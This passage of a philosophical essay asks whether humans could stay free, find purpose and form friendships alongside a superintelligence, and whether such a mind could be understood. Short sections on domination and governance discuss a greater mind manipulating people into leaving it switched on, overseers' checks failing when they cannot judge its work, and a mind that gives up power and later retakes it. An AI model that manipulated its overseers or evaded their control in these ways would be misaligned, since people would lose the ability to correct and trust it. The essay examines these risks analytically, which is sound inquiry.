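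Finally, the machine might come into existence wanting to serve people and never wish to change. Sparrow admits that this case stretches ordinary ideas of freedom to their limits. He thinks people would be unfree even then, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine that could not form certain desires would be an agent at all. Such a design would also make permanent any mistake in the machine's idea of what was good for people.

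That last problem is more serious than Sparrow makes it sound. Suppose a machine could not want to harm anyone, but firmly believed that living alone was bad for people and moved them all into shared houses, including those who objected. By Pettit's definition it would dominate them, because it would not have to follow their own judgement of their interests. People would be free only if the machine could not override their objections, and its inability to wish them ill would not guarantee that.

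Sparrow concludes that people who think research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing the research. He expects people living under one to flatter it and to worry about displeasing it, much as pets try to please their owners. (How well pets actually do is a separate matter.)

### The comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

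1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. Therefore we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must also be perfectly good. If the argument works for a machine, it seems to work for God. Anyone who accepts it should wish that God did not exist, whether or not they believe he does.

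Luck looks for a difference between God and a machine that would let someone accept Sparrow's conclusion and still want God to exist. God's goodness does not provide one, since Sparrow holds that good motives do not prevent domination. Consulting people before acting would not help either, because they still could not remove God from power. And people could not look either God or a machine in the eye as an equal.

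Sparrow also doubts whether something with fixed good desires could be an agent. Luck points out that most readers could not form a genuine wish to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Swinburne's God cannot want to do anything immoral, and believers do not usually think this stops him from being an agent. A superintelligence might therefore be an agent even if it could not want to be unfriendly. On Sparrow's account, people would still be unfree under a God who cannot do wrong. Sparrow says people could be free under a power that was unable to act against their interests, but this God might still act against their interests when that was right.

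The comparison will not trouble everyone. Some atheists hope there is no God, and they can accept the conclusion. Believers can reply that people choose whether to build a machine but not whether God exists. Someone could be glad to live under a God who is good by definition and whose hidden reasons they trust, yet refuse to build a second ruler whose goodness they would have to take on faith. Sparrow's practical advice concerns only what to build, so the comparison weakens it less than it weakens his wish that no friendly superintelligence should exist.

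Luck himself rejects the first step. He imagines a future in which technology corrupts people. They grow so attached to luxury that they decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten it. If their superintelligence can never act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. The second future is better, although people in it are less free. Luck concludes that we should want only "optimal" freedom, the most we can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to.

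The example supports a weaker claim than this. Pettit requires the basic liberties to be choices that everyone can make at the same time, and destroying other civilisations could not be such a choice. On his theory, a power able to prevent this and nothing else would take away no freedom that matters. A police force can stop a murderer without being able to decide whom he marries. Luck's superintelligence could also decide whom people marry, and they would have to rely on its judgement that it should not.

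Luck also mentions the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some uncontrolled power over their children, because without any such power children would lose the care and intimacy they need. She wants the arrangement that dominates children least while still giving them that care and intimacy. Luck accepts that children need protection in ways that adults do not. Children also grow up, and other adults can step in if their parents abuse them. Under a greater mind, people might never outgrow their position and would have no equivalent of those other adults to turn to.

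Luck's most persuasive example is an alien civilisation that could interfere in human affairs but is so wise and kind that it would do so only when it was right. He thinks it would be very self-centred of humans to wish that no such civilisation existed. That seems true, but we can be glad for the aliens' own sake that they exist and still regret that they have power over us. Luck and Sparrow agree that freedom would be lost. Luck denies that the loss would be bad if the right kind of agent caused it, but he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

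### Power or inferiority

Some philosophers think that what is wrong with having a master is ranking below him. Niko Kolodny defended this view in a 2023 book, and Pettit wrote his paper in reply. Kolodny calls the wrong subordination. It can arise from another person's power over you, but also from their having more influence than you over others, or from others respecting them more for no good reason. According to Pettit, there are two further differences between subordination and domination:

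- Subordination has to show in what people do or feel. The stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker one submits to it, for example by being afraid or grateful.
- It exists only between individual human beings. Kolodny thinks it would be a "category mistake" to rank a person below a body such as the state.

Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald, the couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife. If he felt only goodwill towards her and regretted having this power, she would no longer be his subordinate, but he would still dominate her.

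Neither Kolodny's theory nor Pettit's was designed for minds greater than ours, and they give very different results. Under Kolodny's theory, a machine could not subordinate anyone, because it is not a human being. People might still be subordinate to whoever owned or directed the machine, just as he thinks they can be subordinate to the officials who act for a state. If no one owned or directed it, people would have no superior to complain about, although they would be more helpless than before.

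This result is hard to accept. Pope and Kant readily ranked humans below superior beings, even if it may make little sense to ask whether a citizen ranks above or below a parliament. And if Kolodny's theory allowed a greater mind to be a superior, it would still imply that people could end their subordination by refusing to feel fear or gratitude. Refusing might be admirable, but the mind could still do whatever it liked with them. Pettit's theory better explains what would be wrong with their situation, while Kolodny's explains why it might hurt even if the mind never interfered, just as Kant meant his readers to feel small beside the inhabitants of Jupiter.

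Kolodny also objects that nobody can ever be free on Pettit's theory, because everyone is always at the mercy of some group that could join forces against them. Pettit answers that a group that might form is different from an agent that already has power. Drivers follow the rules of the road together, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, so as a group they do not dominate cyclists. A greater mind would not need to find allies or agree on a plan. Even if Pettit's answer failed for human crowds, a danger that depends on millions of people acting together would still differ in an important way from one that depends on a single decision.

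### Whether rulers and ruled must think alike

People already live under the state, which is far stronger than any of them. Pettit thinks they can be free under it if they control it together. They need the right to leave the country, so that the state cannot hold them captive. They need general laws and independent courts, so that it cannot pick on individuals, and elections and the right to protest, so that it cannot choose the laws as it likes. If someone loses out, such as when the state builds a prison near her house, she should have good reason to think that she was just unlucky, and that a fair system could have reached the same decision without anyone wishing her ill.

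Hume thought that an infinitely intelligent ruler could do without general rules. It could decide every case separately and give the most property to the most virtuous people, whereas humans who tried this would never agree on who the most virtuous were. In Pettit's view, rulers must not have the power to decide every case separately, however wisely they might use it.

In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that this kind of control could work on a superintelligence. Rost, who runs an institute devoted to the subject, argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in much the same way. Rawls requires that citizens be able to follow the state's reasons for using its power as it does. Joseph Raz allows people to obey an authority whose reasoning they cannot follow,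 but only if they can judge its record. Pettit requires that people be able to challenge the Government's decisions.

Rost tests these theories on a favourable case. His superintelligence tries to do its job, and a constitution limits it to a task such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Human institutions can overrule or dissolve it, and must regularly renew its authority. He finds that it would still fail four of his six tests because of the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might solve two of these problems, the gradual growth of its powers and the danger of relying on a single ruler. For the other two, legitimacy and domination, he thinks we need new theories.

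He also argues that checks which normally back each other up would all fail if overseers could no longer judge a superintelligence's work, because every check would depend on that ability. By contrast, few people can follow a central bank's reasoning, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them.

Rost considers the objection that he judges a superhuman ruler by standards made for humans, which it was bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, which would not happen if he had rigged the standards. But he also calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to break the checks that work on existing institutions, so it is nearly true by definition that those checks fail under a radical gap. Whether every greater mind would create such a gap is an open question.

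People might be free under a greater mind they did not understand if they could switch it off whenever they chose. Removing a ruler takes less understanding than following its reasons, and voters regularly dismiss governments whose economic policies they could not explain. But the mind might talk people out of using the switch. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so if the mind could manipulate people into leaving it on, they would not really control the switch.

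### What an arrangement would need

People could be free alongside a greater mind without being as intelligent as it is, but only if something other than its own goodwill limited what it could do to them. They would have to be able to stop it for reasons of their own, even reasons it thought foolish, and it would have to be unable to manipulate their judgement at will. The limits would also have to protect each person, because otherwise a majority could use the greater mind against everyone else.

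A greater mind that could only give advice might meet these conditions, as long as people could ignore the advice and the mind could not use it to manipulate them. Several greater minds might also check one another, a possibility that Rost thinks deserves separate study. But people would be free only if they could invoke those checks themselves and the checks worked on their behalf.

A promise from the greater mind would not be enough to make people free. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, whom the Romans appointed dictator in 458 BC and who resigned after sixteen days, once the crisis was over. Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign and could have made trouble for him if he had refused. A greater mind that gave up power in the same way might be able to take it back the next day. People would be freer if it destroyed its means of controlling them, but only if it could not easily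 build new ones.

A greater mind that already had overwhelming power could treat people well, but this could not make them free. Limits on its power would still be worth having because domination comes in degrees. People who controlled their own homes and families would be freer than people who controlled nothing. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to live under such a power. Presumably one would be if humanity would otherwise die out.

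## Would achievement, purpose and friendship lose their value?

People might keep their freedom alongside a greater mind and still have little to do. Anyone who wanted a bridge, a cure or a poem could get a better one sooner by asking the greater mind for it. People would be redundant if nobody needed anything they did because something else would do it better. Redundancy need not violate anyone's rights, and some people would treat it as a long holiday. Others fear that it would make human lives pointless. Who is right depends largely on whether people value their work and their friends only for what these provide, since a greater mind could provide most of it.

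### The humans in the Culture

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent artificial superintelligences called Minds run a rich and peaceful society. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have nearly anything they ask for. But Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) that the Culture cannot satisfy one desire from its own resources, "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends some of its members to help less advanced civilisations.

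Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, argues in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that this would not work, because the Minds could do the good works better and faster too. He compares the humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The children go to war against the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have led the army without them. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken over "the role of main character" and don't need the humans, who "need to be needed".

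Losing the main part in history is the less serious of these complaints, because hardly anyone alive today has one and most people manage without it. Yudkowsky believes that the universe already contains minds far greater than his, and this does not upset him as long as they are somewhere else. Not being needed is worse, because ordinary people depend on one another, as passengers depend on a bus driver to get to work on time.

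One reader of the essay replied that people would always be useful, because trade benefits both sides even when one is better at making everything. Another reader gave an example in which the human's contribution is real but negligible. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one, so the human should make widgets. Together they can produce 1,000 gadgets and 501 widgets, one widget more than the Mind could manage alone. But if the materials that keep the human alive could run a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 2,000 gadgets and 1,000 widgets.

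Yudkowsky does not rule out creating greater minds. He suggests keeping them out of the part of the world where people live their lives, or giving future people emotions that would not make them feel overshadowed. He also thinks humans alive today should be able to grow slowly into greater minds themselves.

### What people might lose by catching up

Agar, who argued that post-persons might rank above us, also doubts that a person would benefit from becoming one. His book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement*, a 2014 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the distinction with MacIntyre's example of chess. Prize money is an external good because it is only a result of playing, while planning an attack or thinking through an endgame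 is an internal good because it is part of playing.

Greater ability keeps producing more external goods, but according to McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, Agar thinks the internal goods increase only up to a point and then decline. He thinks this happens because we appreciate what other people do by imagining ourselves doing it. Someone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what Lionel Messi experiences, but nobody can imagine being a robot that plays far beyond human limits. Another Philosophical Disquisitions post reports that Agar explains our lack of interest in superhuman feats in the same way. People who gained such powers would also be cut off from their own earlier lives, and might no longer see why they had been proud of anything in those lives.

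If we cannot take much interest in feats we cannot imagine performing, a greater mind's feats would not spoil human ones for people who stay as they are. People still watch the hundred metres even though motorcycles are faster than any sprinter.

Agar's case against catching up is weaker. A chess beginner cannot imagine what a grandmaster sees, yet people who become grandmasters gain more from the game than they lose. Someone who outgrew chess might find harder games with internal goods of their own. A slower change would also be less of a shock, because people at each stage could still understand the stage before. Agar could answer that many small steps may end with a person who cares about nothing they cared about at the start. But something like this happens to every child, and Agar counts growing up as a change for the better.

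### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. They would then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work, from deep redundancy, in which machines are also better at almost anything people might do for themselves.

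Bostrom considers the shallow kind a fairly superficial problem. People would need a culture and schools that taught them to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. In an interview with The Creative Process, he said that human worth would have to rest on "what we can be and experience" instead of useful results. Agatonović (2025) notes in an article on the book that work is also a traditional means of self-realisation. But an amateur gardener or violinist can develop her abilities without being paid.

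Deep redundancy would affect the gardener and the violinist as well. People would no longer need to exercise to stay fit if tiny machines could condition their bodies during sleep, or study to learn a language if a machine could write it directly into their brains. Arena Magazine's review of the book highlights Bostrom's observation that many activities we think we value for themselves have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it. Even raising children might become redundant. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could be such a good substitute for a parent that you would be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the job yourself.

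A greater mind would not make people deeply redundant merely by existing. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that to put a skill into someone's brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encoded, and change them without damaging the person's memories or personality. Until a machine could do this, anyone who wanted to understand a book would still have to read it, even if machines wrote better books.

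Bostrom offers five defences against emptiness in a deeply redundant life:

- Pleasure, which could be far more intense than anything people feel now.
- Rich experience, such as a much finer appreciation of music or physics.
- Activities that people do for their own sake.
- Artificial purpose, which comes from goals people adopt in order to have something to strive for, such as climbing Everest.
- Sociocultural entanglement, his name for the ties and traditions that give a particular person something to do.

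People would be needed only for goals that depend on who carries them out. A machine could draw a better house than a four-year-old can, but it could not give her father a drawing by his daughter. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which nobody else can do for them. Bostrom also expects some people to go on wanting human priests and politicians, even if machines had all the same abilities. Humans could therefore never become completely redundant, although it is less clear that drawings and remembrance could fill a whole life, especially a very long one.

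Attempts to create more need artificially are less convincing. Astral Codex Ten describes a scheme in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, to give the climber someone to help. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and the first person could cancel the arrangement. A World Cup team has a better claim to matter, because its supporters would care about the result without any such arrangement.

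The same review doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, weightlifting would lose its suspense. But people also take part in sport for reasons other than suspense about who will win. Most marathon runners train for months knowing they will not win.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that redundant people would fail this test, but asks why loving and appreciating the good would not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this alternative against its rivals nor says how much enjoyment would make up for a loss of meaning. Bostrom may have conceded too much to Metz, because the girl who draws a picture for her father has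 produced something of value that no machine could have produced for her.

### Achievement when nobody needs the result

People can achieve things that nobody needs, but most now look for achievement in useful work. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation creates "achievement gaps", in which a machine does something good and nobody deserves the credit. A doctor who passes on a machine's correct diagnosis, for example, has helped the patient but has not achieved much herself. Achievement gaps mirror the better-known responsibility gaps, in which nobody deserves the blame for harm a machine does.

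A reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation is worrying in general but argues that achievement gaps are less alarming, because the idea rests on several ambiguities. It matters whether people have fewer achievements overall or only different ones. When calculators took over the arithmetic, accountants could move on to harder problems. A greater mind would take over the harder problems too, at least those where only the result matters.

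What people could achieve elsewhere depends on what an achievement is. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes. A process is difficult if it takes enough intense effort. The person must also understand well enough what they are doing, which excludes flukes. In her view, the value of an achievement comes largely from the way it exercises a person's will and reason. A valuable product may add to this, but a climber who reaches a summit has achieved something even if the summit is of no use to anyone.

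On Bradford's account, something can be an achievement even if someone else could have done it more easily. The account even implies that a greater mind might achieve less than we do. If such a mind proved a hard theorem with no more effort than we need to add two and two, its proof would not be an achievement.

Bernard Suits had already defended useless effort in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia where machines supply every need and have answered every scientific question, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do except play games. He concluded that an ideal life would consist of playing games. One of his characters loves discovering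 things and refuses to look up the answers, like someone who does a crossword without turning to the solution.

Suits saw that this might not satisfy people. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of utopia decide that a life spent only on games is hardly worth living. They need to believe they are useful, so they deceive themselves into thinking that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that long-solved problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines, and everyone comes to believe that building houses and doing science are necessary for survival.

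### A theorem proved twice

Suppose a mathematician spends six years proving a theorem by herself, and a greater mind proved it long ago. What she has gained depends partly on whether she knew about the earlier proof.

| | She did not know of the earlier proof | She knew and could have looked it up |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty overcome | Yes | Yes, by choice |
| Skill | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes, though reading might also have given it |
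| Being first | Only among humans | Only among humans |
| Being needed | No, though she thought so | No |

Bradford would count the proof as an achievement whether or not the mathematician knew about the earlier one, since the work was equally hard and she was equally competent. Both cases also include the internal goods that Agar values, such as the moment when she saw how the argument fitted together. Suits would distinguish the cases, because she was playing a game only if she knew about the earlier proof. If she did not, the obstacles seemed necessary to her, and she was doing what mathematicians have always done but was unlucky that the result had already been proved.

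Many mathematicians have rediscovered known results. Srinivasa Ramanujan, working in India with few books, found many results that European mathematicians already knew. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best Indian work was rediscovery. Mathematicians admire these results because they show how good he was, but no journal would have printed them as new. The other third was new by Hardy's estimate, but a far greater mind might have found those results first.

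Being first among humans may be worth more than it sounds. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and few people think that those who have climbed the mountain since then have achieved less. But climbers never thought they were giving the world access to the summit. Many mathematicians do want to discover something that nobody knows, and they can't do that by proving a theorem the greater mind already has. Competitors may feel a similar loss, as the Go champion Lee Sedol did when he retired three years after losing to a machine.

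Understanding is also less secure than it looks in the table. At present, struggling with a problem is one of the best ways to understand it, so the mathematician has a reason to work on the proof herself even if she could read someone else's. If a greater mind could teach her just as well in an afternoon, she would still gain understanding from six years of work on the problem, but understanding would no longer be a reason to do the work.

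How much people would lose depends on their work. A pure mathematician whose chief pleasure is solving problems would lose little. A medical researcher who had spent her life trying to cure a disease would lose more, because the cure was her whole purpose. Yet she could hardly complain if a greater mind cured it first, since that would put her own part in the cure above the patients. Yudkowsky raises a related question about the Culture: what will people who live to rescue others do when they run out of victims? A researcher is needed for a cure only while someone is ill, so a good person would gladly give up being needed in that way, even if she had nothing to replace it.

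### Friendship across a great gap

In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle allows friendships between unequals, such as a parent and child, as long as the better of the two receives more love than they give. But when there is a great gap in virtue, wealth or anything else, he says, people are no longer friends and do not expect to be. His clearest example is the gods, who surpass humans in every good thing. He admits that nobody can say exactly how much inequality a friendship can survive, though it can survive a good deal.

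Aristotle's account of how friends spend their time helps to explain why. Friends live together, which for humans means sharing conversation and thought, not just feeding in the same place like cattle. A speed superintelligence would find human conversation extremely slow and might learn nothing from it. It could run part of itself slowly enough to keep us company, but then only that part might be our friend. The inequality of power would also make friendship harder. Aristotle describes a flatterer as a friend in an inferior position, or someone pretending to be one, and Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to flatter it.

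None of this shows that two minds must be equally able to be friends. They need something they both enjoy and can do together. A physicist and a gardener can be close friends without ever discussing physics, because they both like walking and the same jokes. Whether a greater mind would enjoy anything in our company depends on its tastes, which we can't infer from its intelligence alone. Shannon, who could easily imagine a robot as a friend, may have assumed it would share some of his tastes.

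Aristotle also raises a puzzle about friends, who wish each other the greatest goods. The greatest of all would be to become a god, but a god would no longer be our friend, so it seems we could not wish this for a friend without wishing to lose him. Aristotle answers that we wish good things for a friend for his own sake, as the kind of being he is, so we want him to have the greatest goods he can have while remaining human.

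This answer works only if the friend would in some sense cease to exist by becoming a god. If he would still be himself afterwards, and better off, then wanting him to stay human looks selfish. Parents, after all, want their children to have an education even though it may take them far away. The question could become practical if people could turn themselves into greater minds. Yudkowsky wants them to grow at whatever pace suits a good life, but one of his readers objected that the best pace would differ from person to person, and that somebody would want to go very fast. Friends who started out as equals could then end up as far apart as Aristotle's humans and gods.

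Thomas Aquinas held that charity, the love that joins people to God, is a friendship, so he could not accept that the gap between them rules friendship out. In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, he agrees that friends must wish each other well and have something in common. He quotes the Gospel of John, where Jesus tells his disciples that he will call them friends and no longer servants. In Aquinas's view, humans cannot reach God's level by themselves, so God gives them a share in his happiness. They have it imperfectly now and will have it fully in heaven.

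On Aquinas's view, the greater party can make the friendship possible by sharing what makes its own life good. A greater mind might not want to do this, or might not be able to share all of it. If the best thing in its life was a kind of thinking no human could follow, it could share this only by changing us. Our human friends would then face Aristotle's puzzle about us.

People would also have to meet such a mind before they knew whether it was friendly. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) begins with the "second species" argument, which holds that machines with general intelligence would be like another advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. Carlsmith says the argument is far from airtight, and the rest of the essay is about how to meet such a stranger well. He does not want fear to be the only response, because the stranger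 might be someone who deserves care. But he also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska until one killed him. Treadwell's affection was real, and it was not a reliable guide to the bears. A person could therefore treat a greater mind gently from the first day and still wait a long time before calling it a friend.

### Whether people would still need one another

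A greater mind's effect on friendships between people might matter more than any friendship it offered them. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how much people depend on each other. Everyone is helpless in infancy, and most people are again during illness and old age. We also need others to teach us how to reason about our lives and to correct us when we deceive ourselves. MacIntyre describes communities as networks of giving and receiving, in which people often repay what they received by helping someone else, as when a woman whose parents looked after her nurses a neighbour.

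If a greater mind nursed the neighbour better than she could, and gave her better advice than her friends did, everyone would still receive help but nobody would need to give it. MacIntyre thinks we learn generosity by taking part in these networks, so people might become less generous without noticing. His book also contains a partial answer. He insists that people with severe disabilities belong to the community as fully as anyone else, even if they can give almost nothing of the ordinary kind. If he is right, a person does not have to be useful to belong, although a community in which no one was useful would be new.

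Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character, and observed that those based on usefulness end when the advantage disappears. Business contacts would presumably drift apart if a greater mind handled all their business. But close friends want each other's company even when they have nothing to gain from it. Aristotle asked whether someone who already had everything would want friends, and answered that nobody would choose to have all the other good things if it meant being alone.

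A greater mind might also be better company, since it could be funnier and more patient than any human friend. The best reply is that people care about particular persons, not whoever provides the most. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick observes that someone who loves another person is not looking to "trade up" to a partner with better qualities. Parents do not hand over their children on learning that the neighbours are slightly better at raising children. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible sources of purpose that would survive. He imagines a robot that secretly replaces a parent, is better at parenting, and is so like the original that nobody notices. He thinks something would still be lost, because a different being would be playing the parent's part.

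According to this reply, people might not need each other's help but would still want each other, and a daughter who visits her father in hospital gives him something the best nurse cannot, even if she can't help with his medicines. But if a parent's care were much worse than the machine's, the child's interests would count against keeping it, and affection alone would not settle the matter. Bostrom's example involves only a slight harm, like the one parents already accept when they choose a second-best school because it is close to home.

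The argument also supports keeping existing relationships better than it supports forming new ones. People who already love each other have a reason not to replace one another with something better, but someone choosing new friends has no such reason yet and might befriend the greater mind first. Many friendships begin because people need something, such as a lift to work or help with homework, and only later turn into affection. Fewer would begin if nobody needed such help. A child raised from birth by a kind machine might love it as other children love their parents, and would then have the same reason to refuse a human replacement.

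## Could a greater mind be understood?

How people got on with a greater mind would depend partly on how well they understood it. Understanding a mind can mean at least four things:

- predicting what it brings about
- following its reasons
- sharing its concepts
- knowing what it is like to be it

People often understand someone in one way but not in others. A patient may correctly expect a surgeon to save her leg without understanding how he will do it. A medical student may follow every step of the operation and have no idea what it feels like to be that surgeon. A greater mind might likewise be easy to understand in one way and impossible in another.

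### Predicting the win but not the moves

When a club player faces the world champion, everyone can predict who will win, but hardly anyone can predict how. Someone who knows nothing about chess could calculate the expected score from the two players' ratings. Under the Elo system, which the international chess federation uses, a player rated D points above her opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

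Predicting the moves is far harder. If the club player could predict the champion's move in any position, he could play those moves himself and be as strong as she is. For the same reason, nobody can predict in detail the actions of a mind that is much better than theirs at choosing what to do.

We can predict the result in chess because we know what the players want and because the game rewards skill. If a champion wanted to let a child win, we couldn't predict the result from her rating, and intelligence doesn't help anyone win a fair lottery. People would therefore have to know what a greater mind wanted before they could predict much from its ability. Even then, they might not foresee what it would sacrifice. A spectator who correctly predicts the champion's victory may not expect her to give up a rook to win. Similarly, people who were sure that a greater mind would end a famine would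 still want to know what it would give up to do so.

### Whether a mind could be beyond all interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we would have no ground for calling something a mind if nobody could follow any of its reasons. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) attacks the idea that some people might think in concepts so unlike ours that no one could translate between their language and ours.

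Davidson argues that any evidence that certain noises could never be translated would also be evidence that they were not speech. He admits that this is too quick, because it makes translation the test of what counts as a language, so he supports it by connecting speech with belief. To assert something sincerely, a speaker needs beliefs and intentions as finely detailed as the sentence, and we can hardly discover such detailed beliefs without interpreting the speaker's words. If we cannot translate the noises, we also have no good evidence of the beliefs that sincere assertion requires.

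An interpreter would not solve the problem. Davidson imagines that we can translate the language of Saturn but not that of Pluto, and that Saturnians can translate both. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would begin to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. People would face the same doubt if a moderately greater mind offered to interpret for a much greater one.

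Davidson also argues that we cannot make sense of the idea of a set of beliefs that is mostly true but untranslatable. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must produce a statement for every sentence in it, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into a language we know, so we could not write one for an untranslatable sentence.

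Some people will think that actions alone are enough to show intelligence. If something arranged a belt of asteroids into an enormous telescope, we would call it intelligent before we had translated a word. Davidson could reply that by calling the thing a telescope, we are already interpreting its maker as a being that wants to see distant objects. If the asteroids had served no purpose we could recognise, we would probably have taken them for a natural formation. This is a good reply, but it shows only that we would fail to recognise a mind whose purposes were so foreign to us, not that no such mind could exist.

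The argument also covers only minds that we could not interpret at all. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, so long as it mostly succeeds. A greater mind might talk to us clearly about boats and the weather but also use a few hundred words that nobody could translate.

Interpreting such a mind would still be harder than interpreting a foreigner. Davidson thinks that we can understand other people only by assuming that they are right about most things. If a ketch sails past and a friend who can see it clearly calls it a "yawl" (another kind of two-masted boat), we conclude that he uses the word differently. But when a greater mind seemed to disagree with us, the most likely explanation would often be that we were wrong. If we interpreted it as agreeing with us as far as possible, we would then miss the beliefs we could learn the most from.

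### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asked readers to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp some truths that the rest of us can. Nagel thought there might likewise be beings who could conceive of things that we could not. If a philosopher among the people he imagined argued that no truth could lie beyond what they could express, that philosopher would be wrong, and we have no guarantee that Davidson isn't making the same mistake.

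A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers doubted Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine. Nine-year-olds are clever, and perhaps they fail to understand Maxwell's equations (the basic laws of electricity and magnetism) only because they lack time and information. A nine-year-old brain that kept learning for ever might eventually understand them. Nagel assumes the inability that his example is meant to illustrate by making the mental age permanent. The New York Review of Books review of his book instead used a dog that cannot understand calculus. Nobody thinks the dog just needs more time, but it also has no language, so it is less like us than nine-year-olds are.

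Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects instead that Nagel does not answer Davidson's reasons. Nagel never discusses Davidson's argument from Tarski and explains only why it is natural to think that some truths are beyond us. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

Edward also concludes that Nagel's "we" covers everyone whose mental powers are not dramatically above or below Nagel's own. Someone who has never seen or heard of snow cannot now conceive that it is snowing, but could easily learn to, so snow is still *possibly* conceivable by that person. Something that only a dramatically better mind could conceive is not possibly conceivable by us, because although surgery or technology might turn one of us into such a mind, that person would no longer be one of "us". People who disagree about whether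 humans could ever understand a greater mind may therefore disagree only about whether to count their enhanced descendants as human.

Nagel attacked the claim that everything that exists must be something we could conceive of, and called it a form of idealism. Edward, in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, thinks Nagel misnamed it. Idealists hold that nothing exists independently of minds, but someone could accept the claim Nagel attacked and still believe that mountains, rivers and foxes would exist after the last mind had gone.

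### Truths in familiar words

Edward's main contribution is an example in which nobody lacks a concept. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests then reveal that the child can understand simpler checkmates but will never be able to understand this one. In a short restatement, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says that the child can follow a mate in two moves, but that the explanation of a mate in four is simply too long.

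Such explanations grow quickly. In a mate in four, the losing side replies three times. If it has thirty legal replies each time, the explanation has to cover 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, lines of play. (Checks usually leave far fewer replies, but the number still multiplies with every move.) At a minute a line, the child would need 450 hours to go through them all, and might agree with every line and still not see how the attack worked.

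Adults can be in the child's position too. Computers have worked out perfect play for almost all chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Even grandmasters cannot see the point of most of those moves, though a beginner knows every word needed to describe them.

Davidson and Nagel can therefore both be right. Perhaps we could put every truth into our own language, as Davidson holds, and still be unable to understand some of the resulting sentences. In that case, a greater mind could tell us all its reasons in plain English and we would not understand them.

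### Concepts that a mind cannot form

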